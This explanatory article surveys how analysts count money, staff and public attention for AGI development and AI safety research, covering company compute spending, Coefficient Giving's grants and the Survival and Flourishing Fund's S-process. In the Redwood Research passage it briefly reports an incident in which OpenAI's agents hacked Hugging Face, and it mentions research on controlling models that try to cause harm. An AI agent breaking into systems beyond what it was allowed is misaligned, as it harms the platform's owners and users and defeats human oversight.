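# Funding and public attention for AGI and AI safety research

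## What counts as AGI work, safety research and public attention

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Companies, governments and philanthropists fund both AGI work and safety research, and analysts try to measure how much money, staff and public interest each attracts. Their results depend on how they define each activity and whether they count funding when it is promised or when it is received.

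### AGI and capability work

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Writers have since defined AGI by different criteria.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers who survey experts often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do the work of most occupations as well as an ordinary person. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as close to the economic definition, but based on occupations instead of economic value.

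AGI can also be measured with tests from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten faculties, but they propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They judge that existing tests cannot do this reliably because of large gaps in their coverage of attention, learning and social cognition.

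OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on knowing when AGI had arrived, a difficulty that the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog. According to the blog techtrenches.dev, citing The Information, the companies' 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. After the deal was amended in April 2026, reaching AGI would no longer let OpenAI stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.

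These disagreements affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive much more than they affect estimates of spending. A company that trains a general-purpose model sells access to it and learns from it how to build the next one, so the same spending supports both the product and the long-term aim. Most estimates of "AGI spending" are therefore estimates of spending on general-purpose AI.

Capability work is a wider category than AGI work. It covers research, engineering and computing that make AI systems more powerful or more useful. Training a larger general-purpose model counts as both, while improving a program that only reads mammograms counts only as capability work. If a data centre answers customers' questions by day and trains a new model by night, analysts have to choose whether to count all of its cost or a share.

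### AI safety research, broad and narrow

AI safety research, broadly defined, covers any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A narrower definition includes only work on catastrophic risks from advanced systems, such as large-scale terrorism with AI help or an AI system that escapes human control. Research on how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do fits the narrower definition, while an audit of hiring software for racial bias fits only the broad one. Some AI-related giving fits neither. For example, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 American nonprofits that are exploring how AI can help with local services, the arts and journalism.

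The boundary is unclear, since misinformation appears on some lists of social harms, alongside bias and loss of privacy, and state misinformation appears with surveillance on some lists of catastrophic risks. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for abandoning the narrow sense. They define a project as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They observe that many researchers accept this definition when presented with it, yet in practice treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Because the boundary affects whom politicians consult as experts and how the field sets its priorities, they want each project judged by the harm it could prevent.

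One can accept that argument about how to organise the field and still need two totals. One would cover spending on preventing an AI catastrophe, and the other would cover spending on preventing all harm from AI, including work such as bias audits. Either figure would mislead someone who needed the other.

The line between safety and capability work is harder to draw. Testing whether a model will explain how to make a dangerous chemical is safety research, while enlarging the model so that it scores better at mathematics is capability work. The standard disputed case is training a chatbot to follow instructions, which developers typically do by showing people pairs of answers, recording which they prefer, and adjusting the model to produce more answers of that kind.

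People who count training on human preferences as safety work argue that a powerful system could do great damage if it misread its instructions, for example by following them too literally. They also argue that being able to steer a system is different from making it more capable. Opponents reply that people prefer competent assistants, so training on their preferences is partly training in competence. They add that these preferences mostly concern office tasks such as summarising and writing code.

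*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the general capability of 26 chat models with their results on tests of how well answers suit human preferences. It measured general capability by combining each model's scores on twelve capability tests into a single number, the common factor that explained about 71% of the variation between models. The ranking of models by this number had a correlation of 78.7% with their ranking on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% with their ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure the preference tests were hardly distinct from them.

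The models are old, and the result is more about the tests than the training. A high correlation means that a better score is poor evidence of safety progress specifically. The training may also prevent rare and dangerous failures, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current preference tests would not capture this.

An earlier paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), proposed reserving the term "safety research" for work that improves safety relative to general capabilities. The rule is clear in principle, but applying it requires measurements of both, which budget lines and job titles don't provide. An analyst who counts all instruction training as safety work will credit AI companies with far more safety work than one who counts none. Much other safety research also improves products, so it is similarly hard to classify.

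### Pledges, payments and people

A pledge is money someone has promised in public. A commitment is money a funder has approved in a grant agreement or a budget. A disbursement is money the funder has paid out. Months or years can separate the three, and press reports use the words loosely.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, held a stake worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 but awarded about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion, as Beaty reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026).

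Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), citing the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, reports that by late September the foundation had announced $815 million, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and disbursed nearly $200 million. Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026) reports that by early December it had approved a total of $1 billion and paid out "hundreds of millions". All these sums include programmes such as disease research. The part nearest to AI safety was much smaller. In June the foundation was finalising just over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and by 1 November it had not published a list of them.

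Grants that run for several years are also hard to convert to annual figures. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years. Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects, puts this at €7 million to €17 million a year, a wide range only because the schedule is unknown.

In-kind support is computing time, model credits or staff that a donor gives instead of cash. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Donors usually value these gifts at list price, so the figure can exceed both the donor's cost and the amount the recipient would have spent on the same things if given that sum in cash.

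Regranting means passing one donor's money through a second organisation that picks the final recipients. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. A list of funders can therefore count the same dollar twice, once under each organisation. Manifund cautions that its own table may do this, though not by enough to change the overall picture.

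Even carefully kept public grant lists can be revised later or omit grants. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants. A $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026 was missing from its public database.

Analysts count people in full-time equivalents (FTE), with two half-time researchers counting as one. Most organisations do not publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it, and their estimates depend on whether they include support staff. Coefficient Giving has 217 staff, of whom 43 sit on AI-focused grant teams. Manifund puts its AI staff at 75 FTE by adding to those 43 a share of the people in operations, communications and partnerships.

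### One grant recorded three ways

Suppose that in January 2026 a donor signs an agreement to give $10 million to a regranting fund in three equal yearly payments. The fund then signs an agreement to pass on the whole sum, on the same schedule, to a university laboratory that studies how to supervise advanced AI. (This example ignores the fund's fees.) By the end of the year, three people have each added the grant to a total for 2026.

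| Who is counting | What they enter | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist listing donors' new commitments | The full value of the donor's agreement | $10 million |
| An economist tracking what laboratories receive | The first yearly payment | $3.3 million |
| The keeper of a database of all grants | The donor's grant to the fund and the fund's grant to the laboratory | $20 million |

None of the entries is false, but the laboratory still has only $3.3 million to spend in 2026. If each researcher costs $333,000 a year in salary, computing and overheads, it can fund about ten full-time-equivalent researchers.

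The database total overstates new money because it counts one donation twice. Counting each dollar only where it enters the field, or only where it is finally spent, corrects this. Whether to use $10 million or $3.3 million depends on the question. The full commitment is better evidence of a donor's intentions, but a comparison with a company's yearly spending requires the yearly payment. Comparing $10 million with one year of a company's budget would make safety funding look three times as large as it is.

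### Three measures of attention

Researchers follow public attention through news volume, internet searches and opinion polls.

News volume is the number of articles that mention a term. Their share of everything the same outlets published is a better measure, because outlets grow and shrink. Neither measure shows how many people read an article or whether it was about AI or only mentioned it in passing. Both also count repeated coverage of the same news separately. For example, a worldwide count would include three articles about the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing. The New York Times reported on the filing on 1 December 2026, Slashdot quoted that report the next day, and Eastmoney carried a Chinese account on 4 December.

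Search data are a closer measure of what people look up on their own. Google Trends, the usual source, gives an index from 0 to 100, where 100 is the peak for the chosen period and place, so a rising line does not show how many people searched. The index also does not distinguish searches made out of fear from those made out of curiosity or for homework, and it excludes questions people ask chatbots. The choice of search term also affects the results, because in the United States "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income, a line on the tax return.

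Polls measure opinion directly, including the opinions of people who neither read about AI nor search for it. But answering a poll requires no commitment. A respondent may call AI very worrying when asked about it, yet not mention it when asked to name the most important problem facing the country. The open-ended question measures salience, or how high an issue ranks among a person's priorities. Widespread worry with low salience may put little pressure on a government, because few people will change their vote over it.

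### Neglectedness and the reason for counting

Much of the counting is meant to help people decide where an extra dollar or year of work would do the most good. One factor they consider is neglectedness, meaning how few resources already go to a problem.

The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Let *I* be the value of solving a problem completely, *R* the resources already going to it each year, and *p*(*R*) the fraction of the problem that those resources solve. One more dollar is then worth *I* × d*p*/d*R*, which can be split into three factors:

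*I* × (*R* × d*p*/d*R*) × (1/*R*)

*I* is the importance of the problem. The middle expression is its tractability, or how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. The last factor, 1/*R*, is its neglectedness. An extra $1 million enlarges a $10 million field by 10% and a $1 billion field by 0.1%. If the two problems are equally important and equally tractable, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

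Accounting errors distort the result. If every grant in a field were entered twice, *R* would double and the field would look half as neglected as it is. Moving from the narrow to the broad definition of safety also raises *R*, but it changes *I* as well, because the problem now includes more kinds of harm. An analyst who combines the importance of preventing catastrophe with the budget for all AI harms is mixing two problems. Some writers also use "neglectedness" to mean how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. In this formula *I* already covers size, so substituting that definition for 1/*R* counts size twice.

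A small *R* alone is not a reason to give. A field may be empty because nobody has found a way to make progress. Its tractability is then low, and the product can be small however few people work on it. In a very young field, the first few hundred thousand dollars may also go on finding staff and agreeing on questions, and yield less than the same sum would later. Critics of the framework add that a crowded problem can contain a neglected approach, so a total for the whole field does not show where one more researcher would help most.

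## How much is spent on building AGI

For most of the 2010s, AI researchers worked mainly on narrow systems, such as programs that play chess, and few organisations said they were trying to build AGI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation, tried to list them all. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72, across 37 countries.

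Both surveys relied on public information. For the second, the researchers searched the web, academic papers, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a project as active if they found any sign of activity from the previous three years, even an updated website, so a project that closed in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. They recorded seven attributes of each project, including its country, stated goals, size and attitude to safety. Only 18 of the 72 projects had dedicated work on AGI safety, and the researchers could find no position on the subject for 38.

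The increase from 45 to 72 came almost entirely from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the wider search to 2017, they found at least 70 projects active that year. Both totals are lower bounds, because some projects work in secret before they announce themselves.

The surveys contain little information about budgets, which many projects did not publish. In 2020 the researchers sorted projects into five sizes, mainly by full-time staff, from about five or fewer to about 50 or more. Where a project listed no staff, they looked for its employees on LinkedIn. Most projects were small or medium-sized. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, and the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The top category has no upper limit, so nobody can convert these sizes into a spending total.

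The researchers also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because they thought deep learning projects would otherwise dominate the list. This made sense for a survey of declared AGI projects, but it excluded much of the work that led to today's general-purpose models.

### Data centres

The largest sums now go on data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the biggest cloud companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion of AI capital investments in 2026. Capital investments mostly pay for assets that last for years, such as chips and buildings, but some of this money secures future capacity through leases and power contracts, and some maintains existing systems.

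A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. At that upfront cost, $700 billion would pay for about 18 such data centres. In June 2026, Epoch AI also projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep building at the same rate.

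Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third of world capacity, but some of it served Google's cloud customers and the systems that recommend posts and videos. Epoch AI's first guess is that the two companies' AGI laboratories used about half of the companies' capacity.

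### Private investment

Money raised from investors is easily mistaken for spending. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had raised $141 billion by late October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. An analyst who added up funding rounds would record $141 billion of investment in AGI, even though the company had yet to spend most of it.

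Anthropic could keep so much of the money it raised because its customers paid for most of its work. A young company with no product probably can't do the same, because it has to cover its costs with the money it raises. Funding totals are therefore better evidence of what investors expect than of how much work is under way.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic's costs are unusually visible because it is preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Its securities filing of 2 November 2026 added unaudited results for July to September. Revenue rose to $16.96 billion from $1.38 billion a year earlier, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion from $10.6 billion in the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped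 in the third quarter*).

More than half of those expenses went on computing and infrastructure. These cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. About $5 billion of that went on short-term contracts, which cost much more than the company's multi-year deals for similar capacity. Some of the increase in spending therefore came from higher prices, not more computing. The expenses also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity, which paid for neither research nor customer service.

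The filing also reports a much larger loss, Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter, which should be excluded from any estimate of AGI spending. As Nolan explains, most of it was an accounting charge that arose because the company's convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, had risen in value. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributed the loss largely to computing costs, but the company's total computing costs were less than half the loss.

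Anthropic also reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases for future years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $448 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, as Rubio-Licht reported, which works out to roughly $105 billion a year from October 2026. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

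OpenAI has published nothing as detailed. The commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that the company was expected to list on the stock market in 2027. Outsiders must therefore rely on estimates and leaked accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. Because this figure covers one year, it can be compared with Anthropic's annual computing costs but not with the $895.4 billion.

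*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, found that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, while OpenAI's had grown about threefold a year. He also multiplied Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 by four to get an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Anthropic's total for the 2026 calendar year will be well below that, because it spent much less in the earlier quarters.

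### Research computing and serving customers

AI companies use some of their computing for research and development (R&D), which includes experiments and training new models, and most of the rest for inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests. R&D computing is the closer measure of effort towards AGI, although it also covers routine product improvements and the companies' own safety research.

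Epoch AI reconstructed how OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2024 from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI spread the cost of research computing over "multiple years" in its accounts, so the $1 billion was only the part charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion, which brought total R&D computing, including training, to $5 billion. A three-year schedule would give $6 billion.

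The documents dated from September 2024 and included a forecast for the last three months of the year. They also left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a margin of about half of revenue, which Epoch AI considered plausible.

Later estimates cover Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI took the Chinese figures from documents the companies published when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they rest on press reports of projections from December 2025. Those reports gave revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so Epoch AI estimated that inference cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

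| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic also spent most of its computing money on model R&D in the first half of 2026, even though its sales were growing more than tenfold a year. According to its IPO filing, it spent $8.9 billion on computing in that period and estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

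Training costs quoted for individual models leave out most of this R&D. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 specialised chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives about $130 million, and the three high values give about $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. Much of the rest went on experiments and unreleased models.

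Staff are the other large research cost. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $2.9 billion for staff and all other non-computing expenses. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, compared with $183 million on R&D computing. Neither staff figure separates researchers from sales or administrative staff.

### Government money

Governments fund a lot of AI work, but little of it is specifically for AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found only three AGI projects in 2020 based even partly in a government body. Governments funded other projects for narrower reasons, such as medical research, economic development or military technology.

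The Genesis Mission, an American programme of over $5 billion, pays for using AI in science to speed up discovery in fields such as energy and materials. Some of the money may reach AGI developers as revenue when laboratories buy their models or computing time. The headline figure does not show how much the government has paid out. Even $5 billion in a single year would be less than 1% of the capital spending expected from the large cloud companies in 2026.

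### Why no single AGI budget exists

No company reports AGI spending separately in its accounts, and any split of a general-purpose model's cost between current products and the long-term goal of AGI would be arbitrary. At Google and Meta, the AGI labs also share chips with the companies' other businesses.

Adding the layers together would also count the same money several times. Suppose investors give a model developer $1 billion, which it pays to a cloud company for computing. The cloud company had earlier spent $1 billion on the chips. Totals for private investment, developers' costs and capital spending would each include $1 billion, so adding them would count $3 billion for one set of chips.

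Total capital spending can also be several times the annual cost of the same equipment, especially when companies are building quickly. The builder of a $38 billion data centre may record the whole sum as capital spending within a year or two. If it spread that sum evenly over five years and added the $0.9 billion annual cost of operations, the data centre would cost $8.5 billion a year.

### A low and a high estimate for 2026

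A low estimate can start with research computing at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the best figures. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be $28.7 billion. This is fairly close to the result of applying You's fourfold annual growth rate to the company's 2025 computing costs of $6.8 billion, which gives about $27 billion. For OpenAI, the estimate uses the $50 billion commitment.

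The estimate then excludes the cost of serving customers by applying a 60% R&D share to both developers. This is the lowest share among the four companies in the table above, so the result is cautious.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing in 2026 | $28.7 billion | $50 billion | $78.7 billion |
| R&D computing, at 60% | $17.2 billion | $30 billion | $47.2 billion |

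The low estimate is therefore about $47 billion. It leaves out researchers' pay and every other developer, including Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies. The weakest input is OpenAI's R&D share, because the latest detailed breakdown is for 2024. If OpenAI now used half of its computing for R&D, the total would fall to about $42 billion. Someone who counts serving customers as part of building AGI, because it funds the next model, would use the $79 billion for all computing.

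A high estimate starts from the nearly $700 billion of capital spending that Axios reported. The five leading developers had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so half of that spending, $350 billion, is a generous estimate of their share. This assumes that they will use about the same share of new capacity as of existing capacity. The figure also includes equipment for serving customers and buildings that will not open until later years. Adding the developers' computing bills would count some spending twice, because those bills help pay for the same data centres.

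A broader measure of spending on building AGI could give a higher figure. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, and counting half of that would give almost $500 billion. Counting all of it would be hard to defend, because it would include the computers used for shopping recommendations and ordinary business software.

The range of $47 billion to $350 billion is wide mainly because its two ends measure different things. The lower figure is better for comparing with a year of research spending in another field, because it covers computing used for research during the year. The higher figure is more useful for judging how much companies are investing in the physical capacity that future AGI work would depend on.

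## Philanthropic money for AI safety

Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies and governments. Most of the money comes from a few very rich people, many of whom made their fortunes in technology. It usually reaches researchers through foundations, advisers and pooled funds that look for projects for the donors.

The largest of these organisations is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began funding AI safety in 2015 and also works on global health, farm animal welfare and several other causes. It has given away $7 billion in total, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith,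 2026).

### Coefficient Giving's totals and largest grants

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations get started). By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, including $352 million in August alone, according to Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Many of these commitments cover several years of work, so the 2026 total will be higher than what grantees receive that year.

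Coefficient had not been sure of this growth. In March 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. He expected some teams to put their time into starting new organisations, which at first takes far more work per dollar than renewing existing grants.

These totals differ from those in Coefficient's public database. For 2025, Manifund found 189 grants worth $324.3 million listed under Coefficient's main AI fund, less than the $351 million that Coefficient reports. Manifund then added $85.0 million from a second fund, for global catastrophic risks, to reach $409.3 million, although some of the second fund's grants may be unrelated to AI.

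The database groups grants by fund, while Coefficient's own series adds up particular kinds of work. The database is also incomplete, because staff add some grants months late and leave out others, including several of the largest. Berger counted more than 200 grants in 2025 for technical safety alone, more than the public list shows for the whole AI fund. In autumn 2026 the two funds' lists showed $286.9 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient had committed in August. The database is useful for finding who received a particular grant but is a poor guide to the current year's total.

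Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Smith reported that Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Redwood is known for research on AI control, meaning ways to keep a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. In 2026 it helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Berger told Smith that safety infrastructure of this kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

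Coefficient's staff also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four years. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Spread evenly, the newer Redwood grant comes to at least $35 million a year and the Epoch AI grant to about $23 million. Coefficient therefore funds safety research and, through Epoch AI, some of the main public data on AI companies' spending.

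### A programme officer's investigation

At Coefficient, one staff member usually leads the work on a grant. Staff first look for candidates, mostly through their own research but also by publishing requests for proposals. In September 2026 they launched Project Tailwind, a search for people who want to found safety organisations, with funding of $200,000 to more than $200 million.

The investigator then finds out what the money would pay for. With an existing grantee, this often means asking whether it could achieve more with a larger budget for computing or salaries.

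Coefficient then compares the proposal with other uses of the money. Berger describes the principle as equalising marginal returns, meaning that an extra dollar should do about as much good in any of Coefficient's funds. If it would do more in one fund, money should move there. Coefficient can therefore reject a good proposal because the same money would do more good elsewhere.

If the investigator recommends the grant, typically only one other person has to actively approve it. The donor, most often Good Ventures, then provides the money. Coefficient cut several steps from this procedure in 2026 to make it faster. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute for AI safety.

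A decision that needs only two people is fast but depends heavily on their judgement. Coefficient responds that the people closest to a grant know most about it. Berger also argues that comparing proposals misses some of the best opportunities. He says many of Coefficient's best grants went to organisations that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder.

Berger's main example from AI safety is MATS, a training programme for researchers. Coefficient first funded it in 2019 with $250,000, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that an early grant can succeed, but weaker evidence about the method, because Berger chose the example and did not list the early grants that failed.

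### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its grant decisions among many people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed the fund since 2019, and it organised between $33 million and $41 million of grants a year from 2023 to 2025. It chooses grants through the S-process, short for "simulation process". The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve outside evaluators, called recommenders.

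An applicant first asks for a Speculation Grant, a fast advance that guarantees a place in the round. About 40 people can approve these advances, and each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The recommenders then read the applications and give each one a marginal utility function, their estimate of how much good each additional dollar would do. The value usually falls as an organisation receives more money, because it pays for its most important work first. Recommenders discuss their numbers and revise them.

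The donor writes a similar function for each recommender, stating how valuable it would be to let that person direct another dollar. Software combines the two sets of functions and simulates where the money would go. The donor can then adjust the amounts before settling them.

As a simplified example, suppose a donor has $400,000 to give in steps of $100,000, and two recommenders, Ana and Ben, score three applicants by how much good each dollar would do.

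| Recommender and amount | Laboratory | Policy group | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, first $100,000 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Ana, next $100,000 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben, first $100,000 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben, next $100,000 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The donor scores Ana at 10 for the first $100,000 she directs, 8 for the second and 5 for the third. Ben's scores are 9, 6 and 4. Each $100,000 goes to whichever recommender has the higher next score.

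1. Ana's 10 beats Ben's 9. She gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she scored highest.
2. Ben's 9 now beats Ana's 8. He gives $100,000 to the training course. The laboratory already has its first $100,000, and he values its next $100,000 at only 3.
3. Ana's 8 beats Ben's 6. She chooses the policy group, at 7, over more money for the laboratory, at 6.
4. Ben's 6 beats Ana's 5. He gives the course another $100,000.

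The course ends with $200,000 and the other two applicants with $100,000 each. If the donor had averaged the two recommenders' scores, the last $100,000 would have gone to the laboratory, because Ana thinks little of the course. The S-process therefore gives some weight to a single recommender's enthusiasm, which a committee that sought agreement might filter out. SFF also directs part of the money by averaging, using a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" whose functions are an average of everyone's, with equal influence for each person.

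After its 2025 round, SFF reran the simulation with $5 million more and with $15 million more, and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). SecureBio, which works on biological threats, would receive $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests what AI models can do, would receive $220,000 and then $990,000. Recommenders evidently thought METR could put more additional money to good use than SecureBio could. The results for the last $10 million are rougher, because SFF had to extrapolate how much Tallinn would defer to each recommender.

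The amount a fund recommends can differ from the amount later paid. Of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2025, it had already distributed $6.15 million through Speculation Grants when it announced the results. Another $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which recipients could claim only if other donors gave too. SFF introduced these pledges partly to make its grantees less dependent on a single funder.

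### The 2026 round and its disputes

Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor for SFF's main round in 2026. By mid-October, after small downward revisions, the fund was recommending $63.13 million across 115 grants, according to Manifund. It had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn was to pay $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million.

The recommenders are split into a main track and two smaller ones, one for work that promotes freedom in a world with advanced AI and one for work that promotes fairness. The freedom track's recommenders directed the most money, even though SFF had planned a small budget for them.

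| Source of the recommendation | SFF's estimate | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom track | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness track | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $10.40 million |

These labels describe who recommended a grant, not necessarily what it is for. In 2025 the freedom track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, but only $1.11 million of the round went to applications that targeted freedom alone. The 2026 result may therefore reflect the donors' trust in three particular people more than new interest in freedom as a cause.

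During the round, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, declined to handle some grants that recommenders wanted to make. SFC did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that the process had caused delays, "confusion and uncertainty", and a backlash from some evaluators.

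SFC had also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Early messages wrongly implied that the panel could veto them, and SFC later said the panel's advice was not binding. In October SFF withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. He had already received a Speculation Grant.

The disputes showed that the S-process algorithm can account for disagreement over how much good a project would do, but not for an organiser's objection to being associated with the project at all. Once SFC began to exclude grants on those grounds, the company's staff took over part of the decision from the recommenders.

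A recommender from that year criticised the process more generally in *SFF is very suboptimal*, calling it slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders. The same person judged the decisions "moderately good", and guessed that they produced over half the value a better system could get from the same budget. The method needs honest scores, since a recommender could exaggerate to win more money for a favourite. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as a recommender in several rounds, credits SFF in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* with unusual success at getting people not to game the system.

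### Lightcone Commons

Some of the people who helped build SFF's software launched a competing platform, Lightcone Commons, in July 2026. It keeps the main idea of the S-process but aims to take less time and to hold a round every month. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, opened the platform to anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year, and ruled out vetoes on what evaluators may recommend. Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators.

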